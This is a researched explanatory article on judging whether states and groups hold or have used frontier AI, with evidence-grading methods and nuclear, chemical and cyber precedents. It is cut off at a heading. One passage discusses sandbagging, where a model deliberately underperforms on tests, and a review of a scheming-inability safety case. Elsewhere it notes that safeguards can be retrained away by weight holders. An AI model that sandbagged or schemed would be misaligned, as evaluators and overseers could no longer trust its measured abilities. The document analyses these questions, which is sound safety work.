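# Who holds frontier AI capabilities and who has been shown to use them

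## What it means to hold an AI capability and to have used it

Governments, news organisations and security companies often say that a state, a firm or an armed group "has" advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This can mean anything from having ordered a shipment of chips to having used software to pick out a target in a real military operation. In between are a paid account with a software company, a downloaded file, a prototype shown at an arms fair and a successful exercise. Public arguments since 2020 about drones in Libya and Ukraine, targeting software in Gaza and hackers who work with chatbots are largely about which of these situations the evidence supports.

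Holding a capability is different from demonstrated use, which means use in a real operation, supported by evidence that others can examine. There are two forms of holding, and telling them apart requires knowing a little about what an AI model is.

### Models, weights and two ways of holding them

Developers train a model by running a program over enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. A model often has billions of weights. When training stops, they fit in a file, and anyone with enough chips can run the model from a copy of that file exactly as well as from the original.

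A frontier model is one at or near the best measured performance of its time, so a model can fall behind the frontier without changing when a rival releases something better. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academics test AI, defines the frontier as the publicly available language model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0, and its later Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. Developers also keep unreleased models, which a public ranking cannot include. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, considers the United States and China firmly in the lead in frontier development, with most of the investment, computing power and talent.

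An actor is a holder if it has either access to a model or possession of one. Access means being able to use a model over a network while the weights stay on the supplier's machines. The supplier can log the user's requests, refuse them, or close the account. Possession means having the weights and the means to run them, so that no supplier can cut off the use. The easiest way to get possession is to download an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone, but an actor can also train its own model or steal someone else's weights. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, passes on some abilities without the weights.

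For most armies, the realistic way to use the best models is through access granted by a supplier. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models but later dropped the ban, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that this let smaller states license proprietary models for military work. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* points out that the buyer inherits a foreign product team's training data and design assumptions, and may not know what the system will refuse to do. An army that holds the model itself cannot have it switched off by the supplier, but it still depends on chips from abroad. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, argues that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of the supply chain for itself, however much it spends.

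### Seven claims

A statement that an actor "has" AI can mean any of seven things. The examples below concern an imaginary navy that wants software to spot smugglers' boats in drone footage.

| Claim | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The actor has the inputs | The navy has bought 2,000 chips and kept years of footage | Whether anyone has trained or run a model with them |
| 2. It has access | Its analysts use a commercial model through a cloud account | How long the supplier will allow it |
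| 3. It has possession | Its engineers run an open-weight model on a server at the base | Whether they can do anything useful with it |
| 4. It has built the model into a working system | The model reads the live video, and alerts appear on the operators' screens | How often the alerts are right |
| 5. It has shown the ability in a test | In an exercise the system finds 18 of 20 decoy boats | Whether it copes with real smugglers in bad weather |
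| 6. It has used the ability in an operation | On a real patrol, officers board a boat after an alert | Whether they would have boarded it anyway |
| 7. The use changed the result | Without the alert, the patrol would have let the boat pass | Whether the system would help as much next time |

Some of the numbered categories imply others, but a higher number does not always imply all the lower ones. An actor that changed a result by using a model has, trivially, used it. An actor that used a model in an operation also held it at the time and had some working arrangement for using it, even if that was only an officer typing into a chat window.

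Use does not imply possession. A hacking group may have run its whole campaign through a commercial account that the supplier then closed, so it no longer holds the capability. Possession also does not imply use or skill. A militia can download an open-weight model without having anyone who knows how to connect it to a camera. An actor that possesses a model does need some of the inputs to use it, because running the model takes chips, though far fewer than training a frontier model. Access through a supplier requires hardly any of these inputs, which is a large part of why it appeals to users.

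Most confusion comes from treating evidence for claims 1 to 5 as evidence for claim 6. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) includes a photograph of four HX-2 drones made by the German company Helsing, captioned as AI strike drones. It was taken in February 2026 at an innovation centre of the German armed forces in Bavaria. The photograph establishes that the hardware exists and that the German military hosted it at the centre. Establishing how well the software steers, or whether anyone has fired such a drone at an enemy, requires other evidence.

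Claim 7 is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and armed forces do not run the same operation twice. An official who calls a system "decisive" makes this claim, usually without offering the comparison.

### Why a failed test proves little

Other people can repeat a test, and a success is good evidence of a capability. If a model with certain tools breaks into a practice network, then that combination can break into that network, provided the answers were not already in its training data. A failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because the testers may have failed to bring it out.

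Researchers use the term elicitation for the work of bringing out a capability that a model has. It includes better instructions, further training on examples, more time to reason, and an agent framework, which is software that lets a language model plan steps and run tools. Gringras and Salahshoor report that the research organisation METR found that, on some tasks, such choices changed results much more than a change of model version did. Small losses also compound. If nine settings each keep 95% of a model's performance, 63% of it remains, and if each keeps 90%, only 39% remains. This calculation assumes that the settings act independently, which Gringras and Salahshoor call a simplification.

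Gringras and Salahshoor's audit gives some idea of how far published failures lag behind the best systems. Among the 12,668 papers for which they could estimate a distance, the median paper tested models 10.45 index points below the frontier of the day, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure depends on estimated test dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and a scoreable model, the median gap was smaller, at 3.52 points, but still below the frontier. Even so, 52.5% of abstracts drew their conclusions about "AI" as a whole. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so their audit doesn't show how many of the failures a newer model would have reversed.

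Safeguards make a negative test result even harder to interpret. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. An actor who has the weights can retrain the model to comply, so a test through an ordinary account may understate what that actor could do. Some developers plan for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites one whose policy promises "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" to avoid underestimating a model. It gives the developer half marks on this point because the developer did not show that its efforts would match those of a determined attacker.

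A model may deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind once argued, partly from test results, that one of its models was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argued that the results were lower bounds on ability, since a model with even modest strategic awareness would have a reason to do badly. It also found that only two of the five stealth tests gave real support to the company's claim. It treated failure on the tasks as some evidence that the model lacked the underlying skills, but far from proof that it could not act covertly once deployed.

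*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes the gap between tests and deployment, says that limits in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a system has a dangerous hidden ability. It also distinguishes ability from propensity, since a system that can complete a task may seldom attempt it or may work under rules that block it.

### Kinds of evidence and how analysts grade them

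An actor is best placed to know what capabilities it has and whether it has used them, but it often also has the most to gain from what it says about them. States have reasons both to hide weapons and to show them off, so neither their silence nor their boasting is fully reliable evidence.

A supplier's records are direct evidence of access because they can show which account asked for what, and when. They are weaker evidence for attribution, which means identifying who carried out an act, because an account name may be false. They also don't show what a user does with an answer after copying it elsewhere, and the supplier chooses which records to publish. Tenders and court filings include dates and sums, and they are written for purposes other than impressing the public. However, a tender only shows what an office wanted to buy, and a filing presents one side's case.

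Wreckage, malicious code, server logs and video can show that an event took place and sometimes which equipment was there, but they seldom show which software made the decision. For example, a drone that found its own target can leave the same debris as one controlled by a pilot.

A named witness has a reputation to lose, while readers cannot check an unnamed official's position or motives. In both cases, it matters whether the person saw what they describe or heard about it. The British scheme in *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)*, from the tax authority HMRC, gives one grade to information the source knows personally and another to information the source does not know personally but other information corroborates. Independent tests are the last kind of evidence, with the limits already described.

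Intelligence services have graded such material since the 1940s with the Admiralty code, which rates the source and the information separately. A draft of edition B of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* gives the source a letter and the information a number. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (not reliable at all), with B meaning "usually reliable". The numbers run from 1 (fully credible) to 5 (improbable), with 2 meaning "probably true" and 4 meaning "doubtful". An F or a 6 means that the analyst has no basis for a judgment.

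A report that is probably true, from a source that is usually reliable, rates B2. NATO tells analysts to rate the source and the report independently, so that trust in the source does not raise the rating of a weak report, and to consider whether the source had access to what it reports. An older NATO agreement from 2003, which Dragos reproduced on a researchers' forum, is stricter about the top mark for a report. It requires confirmation from another source for a "1" and allows at most a "2" when analysts cannot guarantee that the sources are independent.

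The code is awkward to apply to new technology. Under the 2003 definitions, information is less credible the further it departs from the target's known pattern of behaviour, as the first use of any weapon does. An accurate report of a first use might therefore be rated "4" at the time. An unnamed official quoted once in a newspaper is an "F" to every reader outside the newsroom, however senior the official is.

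People also struggle to keep the two ratings separate. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts judged rated items. Their judgments of trustworthiness depended more on the letter, which rates the source, than on the number, which rates the information. This is a good reason to ask what evidence a respected institution has when it repeats a claim about military AI.

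The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022) is the fullest standard for public material. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the University of California, Berkeley, for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses. It defines open-source information as anything that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. Under the protocol, investigators search for information, decide what is relevant, collect it, preserve it with a digital fingerprint that exposes later changes, and verify it before analysing it.

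OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* divides verification into three parts. Investigators examine the source, including who first posted the item, their affiliations, and how soon after the event they posted it. They check the file for signs of alteration. They also check the content by matching landmarks to a map, estimating the hour from shadows, and looking for outside corroboration. A written report should then state its gaps and uncertainties as well as its findings. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that reporters need their own protocol, and mentions that they can already match weapons in footage against a public database of munitions. These methods were made for identifying weapons and places, so they can locate a missile strike to within metres without showing whether a language model summarised the intelligence behind it.

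### A worked example

Grades sort evidence without adding it up. Bayes' rule does the adding. It takes the probability of a claim before the new evidence (the prior, *p*), the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true (*t*), and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false (*f*). The probability afterwards is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst gives a 30% chance that a certain army has a drone able to find targets by itself. The army's leaders then announce that they have one. Leaders would claim this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, since the claim takes little effort and may worry a neighbour. Of 1,000 armies in this position, 300 have the drone and 270 of them claim it, while 700 lack it and 420 of them claim it anyway. So 270 of the 690 claims are true, and the probability rises from 30% to about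 39%.

Now suppose the analyst obtains a detailed test record instead of a boast. Such a record would turn up 80% of the time if the drone existed and 5% of the time if it did not. That gives 240 true cases against 35 false ones, or a probability of about 87%. In NATO's doctrine, 10–40% is "unlikely" and 60–90% is "likely", so the claim is likely with the test record, whereas it was unlikely with the boast. Even when the drone exists, a test record is less common than a boast. It is still stronger evidence, because it is 16 times as likely to appear if the drone exists as if it does not, compared with 1.5 times for the boast.

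Repeated reports can distort this calculation. If three newspapers carry the same announcement and the analyst counts each as new evidence, the 30% rises to about 59%, even though the second and third articles add no information. NATO calls this circular reporting.

By the same arithmetic, a failed test may be weak evidence that a drone lacks a capability, especially if the testers made little effort. If a capable drone passes a careless test only 40% of the time and an incapable one passes 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the drone is capable from 30% to about 21%. If the testers work hard enough for a capable drone to pass 80% of the time, and an incapable one still passes 5% of the time, a failure lowers that probability from 30% to about 8%.

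### What public trackers count

The *Global Military AI Tracker*, a website last updated on 9 June 2026, records "Documented Military AI Activity" in all 73 countries it covers. Under the site's own definitions, this is a much weaker claim than saying that 73 armed forces use AI.

One category is partnership with a developer of large general-purpose models. It covers technology that a military, an intelligence service or a defence contractor has deployed or contracted for, as well as technology "credibly positioned for use" by them, which does not establish that they have access to it. A second category, for suppliers of task-specific military AI, also includes "enabling platforms and infrastructure", which may only be inputs. A third covers domestic programmes and includes "defense-relevant drone/autonomy activity", though the details add a hedge where a country has only drones. A country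 can qualify for any of the three without having used the technology in an operation.

The perfect score is also partly due to how countries were selected. Countries qualify by military spending or troop numbers, by appearing as middle powers in the academic literature, or by having "documented defense-AI activity", and any country included for that last reason is certain to show activity. The sample excludes the United States and China, even though they lead in frontier AI. We can therefore infer little from the count about the share of the world's armed forces that hold frontier models, and nothing about the share that have used one.

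The site does not name its operator, so a reader who does not know who runs it would rate it F on the Admiralty scale (reliability cannot be judged). It describes its material as official announcements, press releases, defence journalism and think-tank research from 2024 to 2026, and gives details of individual deals that a reader can trace and grade one at a time. It can be useful as an index of who is buying and selling.

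Other trackers cover different things. *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies* (MacKenzie) describes a map of 45 countries by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on technology policy. The map compares rules on matters such as procurement and ethics, and a country may have detailed rules for systems it has never fielded. ArmsWatch, a volunteer effort that so far covers the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Israel and Ukraine, is closer in design to intelligence practice because its author promises to give every entry a confidence level and links to sources, and to label speculative reports.

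## Nuclear arms, nerve agents and a stolen exploit

Long before AI, governments had to distinguish between having a weapon and using it. Their success depended mostly on how much physical evidence the weapon left. A nuclear arsenal requires reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build and are hard to hide. A nerve agent carries chemical traces of how it was made. A hacking tool is only a file, so outsiders have usually learned who had one after catching somebody using it.

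### Estimating a nuclear arsenal

Estimates start with fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the explosion. As a rule of thumb, a reactor running on natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium for every megawatt of heat it produces for a day. Suppose satellite pictures suggest that a 40-megawatt reactor ran for 250 days last year. Over those 10,000 megawatt-days it would have produced about 10 kg of plutonium, enough for two warheads if the designers use 5 kg in each. Two is an upper limit, because the state may have left the plutonium in storage.

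As a second check, analysts can count missile silos, submarines and bombers from orbit, although one missile may carry several warheads or a conventional one. Treaties have allowed closer measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained experts can independently check such physical measurements, and that AI systems have no equivalent yet.

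Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material itself, under agreements called safeguards. Most states have accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) lists four states that still have an older type of agreement covering only some of their facilities: India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

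Seismometers detect underground tests. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, whereas an earthquake slides blocks of rock past each other, so an explosion produces strong compression waves and comparatively weak surface waves. Seismologists use this difference to identify a test and then estimate its size from the magnitude. One common formula for hard rock is

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

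where *m* is the magnitude of the compression waves and *Y* is the yield in kilotons of TNT. North Korea's test in September 2017 registered about 6.1, which gives roughly 160 kilotons. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the yield by a factor of almost two, and the constants depend on the local rock. A test is very strong evidence that a state has a working device. The lack of one proves little, since the simplest uranium design is reliable enough to use untested, as the United States did at Hiroshima.

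Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but such evidence strongly suggests that it does. Its governments have said for decades that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and it has never joined the NPT. The evidence includes the reactor at Dimona, which is outside IAEA safeguards; aircraft and missiles that could carry warheads; and photographs of the Dimona site that Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, gave to a British newspaper in 1986. Researchers often estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads. They derive this number largely from the plutonium that Dimona could have made, so it is much less certain than the judgment that the arsenal exists.

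Whether Israel has ever tested a nuclear weapon is still disputed. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the far southern ocean, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A White House panel of scientists thought it was probably something else, but other analysts suspect an Israeli test. South Africa was also a suspect at the time, but according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), it did not complete its first device until that November.

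### South Africa's dismantled arsenal

South Africa's programme grew out of a study of nuclear explosives for mining, and in 1974 the prime minister redirected it towards a limited deterrent. Engineers drilled two test shafts in the Kalahari desert but abandoned the site in 1977, after Soviet and American satellites spotted it. When the government stopped production in November 1989, it had six completed devices and the uranium core of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990. By 6 September 1991 workers had melted down all the uranium from the weapons. South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect ten days later.

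South Africa then declared its nuclear material to the IAEA without mentioning that some of it had been in bombs. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Belfer Center, 2014), by the former head of IAEA safeguards Olli Heinonen, notes that this first report mentioned no signs of a weapons programme. It adds that the report did find "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium accounts of both enrichment plants. De Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993. Two members of the IAEA team were at the state's Atomic Energy Corporation that day, following up on the inventory. Inspectors had been checking uranium from dismantled weapons for more than a year, but South Africa had not told them where it came from.

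They now had to check whether the declaration was complete, which is harder than checking whether it is correct. To confirm that a declared ingot exists, an inspector can weigh it. To rule out an undeclared one, inspectors have to reconstruct everything the plant ever produced. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and the accounts should balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted leftovers + losses.

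Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium and nearly all of it ended up as leftovers. The leftovers would hold about 400 kg of uranium-235 if they averaged 0.40% uranium-235, and about 420 kg if they averaged 0.42%. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as the amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb. A small error in an old measurement could therefore hide about 20 kg, most of that amount, or make it seem that this much was missing.

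The IAEA team made four more visits and examined thousands of operating records, including technical reports on chemical losses specific to the pilot plant's process. The apparent discrepancy in that plant's accounts shrank substantially. The team judged it reasonable to conclude that the plant could have made about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. A separate audit of transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company, concluded that all the weapons-grade uranium supplied for the bombs had come back.

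Checking what had happened to the weapons was more difficult, because South Africa had already destroyed most of the parts and documents. Staff had kept brief handwritten lists of dismantled components for the deliverable devices, but told the team they had kept none for the demonstration device. The inspectors compared identification numbers on the surviving parts with log books from the weapons' construction, and the numbers matched. They then recommended that South Africa destroy any remaining parts and drawings that revealed the design, and destroy the archive after three months. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, says his first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analysed. However, drawings kept as evidence could also help someone else build a bomb.

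According to South African History Online, a history website, the IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled all seven weapons, including the unfinished one. The IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Doubt about the old programme may not explain the whole delay, because the IAEA reserved that finding for states that had also accepted a stricter inspection protocol, which South Africa adopted in 2002.

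Inspectors can also establish that a programme no longer exists, given enough access. Kelley writes that by 2003 the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme, using a large standing team and years of earlier inspections, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. In Libya, which gave up its programme later that year, Western intelligence agencies already had a good view of its dealings with the Pakistani smuggling network of A. Q. Khan. Everyone was surprised, however, that the Libyans also had drawings and instructions for a nuclear device. The agencies had tracked the trade in enrichment equipment better than they had tracked the documents.

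### Sarin at Khan Shaykhun

On the morning of 4 April 2017, sarin spread through part of Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria outside government control. It killed about 100 people and injured at least 200. Syria had joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013, and international teams had removed its declared stockpile in 2014. The attack therefore raised the question of who still held sarin, as well as who had used it.

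The OPCW, which oversees the treaty, sent a fact-finding mission, which concluded in 2017 that a large number of people had been exposed to sarin or something like it. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. That was the job of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which published its conclusion that October in its *Seventh report* (2017).

The chemical evidence came from impurities. Syria's sarin was binary, meaning that its makers combined two main ingredients: isopropanol, a common alcohol, and methylphosphonyl difluoride, or DF. Every method of making DF leaves by-products, some of which carry over into the sarin. The OPCW had kept samples of Syrian DF in 2014 before the rest of the stockpile was destroyed, so a laboratory could compare five of them with samples from in and around the crater at Khan Shaykhun.

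All five stockpile samples and the samples from the town contained an impurity that the investigators called PF6. Experiments showed that making DF with hydrogen fluoride produces PF6. Making DF with another commonly used chemical does not produce it, nor does long storage, and distillation does not remove it. Hydrogen fluoride is a dangerous gas, so its use pointed to production in a chemical plant. Two of the five stockpile samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. Laboratory tests showed that sarin made from DF containing phosphorus oxychloride has two further types of impurity, and the samples from the town contained both.

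The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism concluded that the DF had very likely come from Syria. It stated that this finding did not identify who had released the sarin. The match is therefore evidence about possession, and the case that the Syrian government used the sarin depended on other, more contested evidence.

Experts thought that a heavy object with little explosive had made the crater, most likely an aerial bomb of 300 to 450 kg. The Syrian government proposed instead that someone had set off a charge beside a 25-litre container of sarin on the ground. The experts considered this less likely because the blast would have done more damage nearby, but they could not rule it out. Authenticated video showed explosions across the town between 6:42 and 6:52, and the Mechanism found that a Syrian aircraft had been in the immediate vicinity at about that time. Khan Shaykhun did not appear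 in Syrian flight records. After considering eight scenarios, the Mechanism said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible.

The Mechanism's report also describes weaknesses in the evidence. Investigators never visited the town because it was too dangerous, and somebody had filled the crater with concrete. They had no record of who had handled the bomb fragments between the crater and the laboratory. Hospital records showed 57 patients admitted before the attack. The Mechanism did not investigate this discrepancy and could not determine whether it resulted from staging or poor record-keeping. One patient's blood tested negative for sarin while the urine tested positive for a breakdown product, a combination that medical experts called impossible. The Mechanism attributed this to contaminated samples and judged that the irregularities did not overturn its conclusion.

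Syria and Russia rejected the findings at the Security Council on 7 November 2017, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Government, ‘Islamic State’ Known to Have Used Gas in Syria*. Syria's representative said that any advanced country could have made the DF, or that a third party could have kept some of the destroyed stock. He complained that the report used "likely" and "unlikely" 32 times. Russia's representative said that the impurities were not unique markers and that someone could have made the chemical elsewhere to incriminate Damascus. He also objected that investigators had not visited the site or looked for sarin at the Syrian air base. Some countries with less at stake also had doubts. Ethiopia's representative asked how the Mechanism could be so confident given the irregularities, and Kazakhstan's found the evidence about the aircraft unconvincing.

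A forger would have needed to reproduce a dangerous industrial process along with its particular impurities, so independent manufacture is possible but unlikely, though the Mechanism wrote only that the markers were "believed to be unique". Diverted stock is harder to dismiss on chemical grounds, because stolen Syrian DF would produce the same match. The crater and the aircraft are the main evidence against diversion, but the lack of a site visit and handling records weakens that evidence. The finding against Syria is well supported overall, but much of the confidence in it comes from the combination of evidence. The Mechanism's mandate lapsed later that month after Russia vetoed its renewal.

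### The NSA's tools and their other users

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner does not allow, such as break into a computer. Security researchers call the flaw a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it and so has not fixed it. Intelligence agencies value exploits for zero-days and try to keep them secret.

On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of such tools. Researchers call the hackers behind the tools the Equation Group and widely believe them to be a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions, wrote more cautiously that the tools "purportedly" came from the agency. The best known was EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Windows file sharing to run code on other computers over a network. Microsoft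 had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. In June NotPetya, which also used the leaked tools, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and left many computers unusable. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each in the billions of dollars, while Check Point, an Israeli security company, puts WannaCry's in the hundreds of millions. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility. Because anyone could download the tools after the leak, investigators needed other evidence to attribute the attacks.

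Two later discoveries showed that other groups had versions of these tools before the leak. In May 2019 *Buckeye*, a report by the American security company Symantec, traced one case to a group that had spied on organisations in the United States and elsewhere since at least 2009. Symantec did not name a country, but SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* reports that other researchers had linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security.

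Buckeye used a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group program that gives an intruder continued access to a computer, and delivered it with its own exploit tool, Bemstour, rather than with EternalBlue. Symantec's earliest example is an attack on a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later, the group used Bemstour on an educational institution in Belgium. Both attacks came more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released DoublePulsar. Buckeye's version also supported newer editions of Windows than the leaked one.

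Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools. It thinks the group may have rebuilt them from network traffic recorded during an Equation Group attack, and it sees less evidence for a theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's software for managing its tools, which suggests it had obtained only a few of them. Buckeye appeared to stop operating in mid-2017, but someone kept using Bemstour and the DoublePulsar variant until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether this was the same group or another one that had received the tools.

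Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, reported an exploit to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw it used in March 2017 and attributed the attack to a Chinese group known as APT31. Four years later, Itkin and Cohen (2021) of Check Point showed in *The Story of Jian* that APT31's exploit, which they called Jian, was a copy of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit from 2013.

The code contained evidence of copying. Both programs named a hidden window "h", used the same arbitrary numbers, and contained the same meaningless pair of East Asian characters. None of these affected whether the exploit worked, so two teams are unlikely to have chosen them all independently. Other details showed that APT31 had copied the Equation Group. Equation Group exploits had used the window name "h" since at least 2008. Jian also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code made sense in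 the Equation Group's version because it shared a component with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's programmers had apparently left it in without understanding its purpose.

Unlike Buckeye, APT31 seems to have had the Equation Group's actual files. Itkin and Cohen suggest that it captured them during an American operation against a Chinese target or a third party, or by breaking into the Equation Group's own systems. Timestamps put the copied exploit in October 2014 and the finished tool in May 2015. Programmers can falsify timestamps, but Lockheed Martin caught Jian before the leak, so it must have existed by then. More than six years passed after the apparent copying before the public learned that APT31 had an American exploit. The leaked collection also contained a fourth, related exploit, which had been on a public website for almost four years without any public discussion,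 as far as Itkin and Cohen could tell.

Both cases became known because someone used the tools where a defender could record them. A group that copied the same files in 2014 and never used them would probably have left nothing for Symantec or Check Point to find. The public record therefore covers only holders who used their tools and were caught, and we can infer little from it about how many others there were.

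### When holders reveal what they have

A secret capability cannot influence a rival who does not know about it, but a rival who learns of it may find a countermeasure. Green and Long introduced this problem in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) using the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but fails to tell anyone in time. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later and longer treatment in the journal *International Security*, they argue against the view that states have few incentives to disclose such capabilities. They expect states in a long peacetime competition to reveal a capability more readily if something else could do the same job and if they doubt that the rival could counter it.

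Nuclear weapons fit the second condition well. Knowing that a country has warheads does not give its enemies a reliable way to stop them, so the knowledge can act as a deterrent. Israel gets much of this deterrence without declaring its arsenal, because its neighbours already believe it exists. Declaring it might add little deterrence and could increase the pressure on Israel to disarm or on its rivals to arm.

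South Africa kept its arsenal secret for as long as it had one, but it was prepared to reveal the weapons in a crisis, which fits the idea that a deterrent must be known. According to the IAEA, it designed its first device so that it could quickly carry out an underground test "to demonstrate South Africa's nuclear weapons capability" if the need arose. It never carried out the test, so nobody can say whether the demonstration would have worked.

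The theory explains less about the Khan Shaykhun attack, which took place during a war and used an illegal weapon. If the Mechanism was right, Syria's main reason to deny having sarin was to avoid punishment, and the risk of countermeasures mattered much less. An attack can also frighten people within reach of a government's aircraft even if the government denies it at the United Nations.

Exploits come closest to the kind of capability that disclosure ruins, because a software company can release a fix for everyone, but they can keep some of their value. WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread two months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, so the exploit was still useful to attackers after it was no longer secret. The NSA's collection contained several exploits for some tasks, which meets Green and Long's first condition to some extent. But the leak is poor evidence about when a state would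 choose to reveal such tools, because the Shadow Brokers, not the NSA, decided to publish them.

An agency can also reveal an exploit to a rival by using it. If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, Buckeye learned from an American attack and kept quiet about it. The Equation Group would have gone on treating its tools as secret while Buckeye was already using them.

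## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Two Chinese hacking groups used American exploits for years before the public knew the groups had them, but with the strongest hacking models of 2026, the public heard about the capability first. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it could find flaws in important software and write exploits for them by itself. In June it followed with Mythos 5 and with Fable 5, a limited version for the general public. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Outsiders know about these models' hacking abilities mostly from tests and the developers' statements.

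### Who has the weights and who has access

Anthropic and OpenAI each possess the weights of the models they trained, and neither has offered them for download. OpenAI announced that customers would also be able to use Astra through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, so copies of the weights may be on machines those companies own. Even then, Microsoft and Amazon would not fully possess the weights if OpenAI could end the arrangement.

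Anthropic supplies Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations find and fix flaws in their software before attackers do. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and reports a total of roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries by late May. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* also gives 150, but without describing them as additional. All three articles probably describe one expansion, from about 50 organisations to about 200.

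The best evidence of Mythos in real use comes from these partners' defensive work. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws between April and late May. IBTimes UK adds that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model. Anthropic's total describes its own product, and outsiders cannot inspect flaws that haven't been fixed yet. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see what Mozilla changed, but not how many of the flaws its engineers would have found without Mythos.

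| Holder | What it has or had | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Possession of Mythos | Announced |
| OpenAI | Possession of Astra | Announced |
| Glasswing partners | Access to Mythos | Anthropic announced the programme and its launch partners |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access for testing | The institute published results |
| NSA | Access to Mythos | Reported; the agency declines to comment |
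| Allied governments | Access to Mythos | Reported, mostly without names |
| Selected testers | Access to Astra's full hacking abilities | OpenAI announced the group |
| OpenAI's other customers | Access to Astra with safeguards | Announced |

### The order of 12 June

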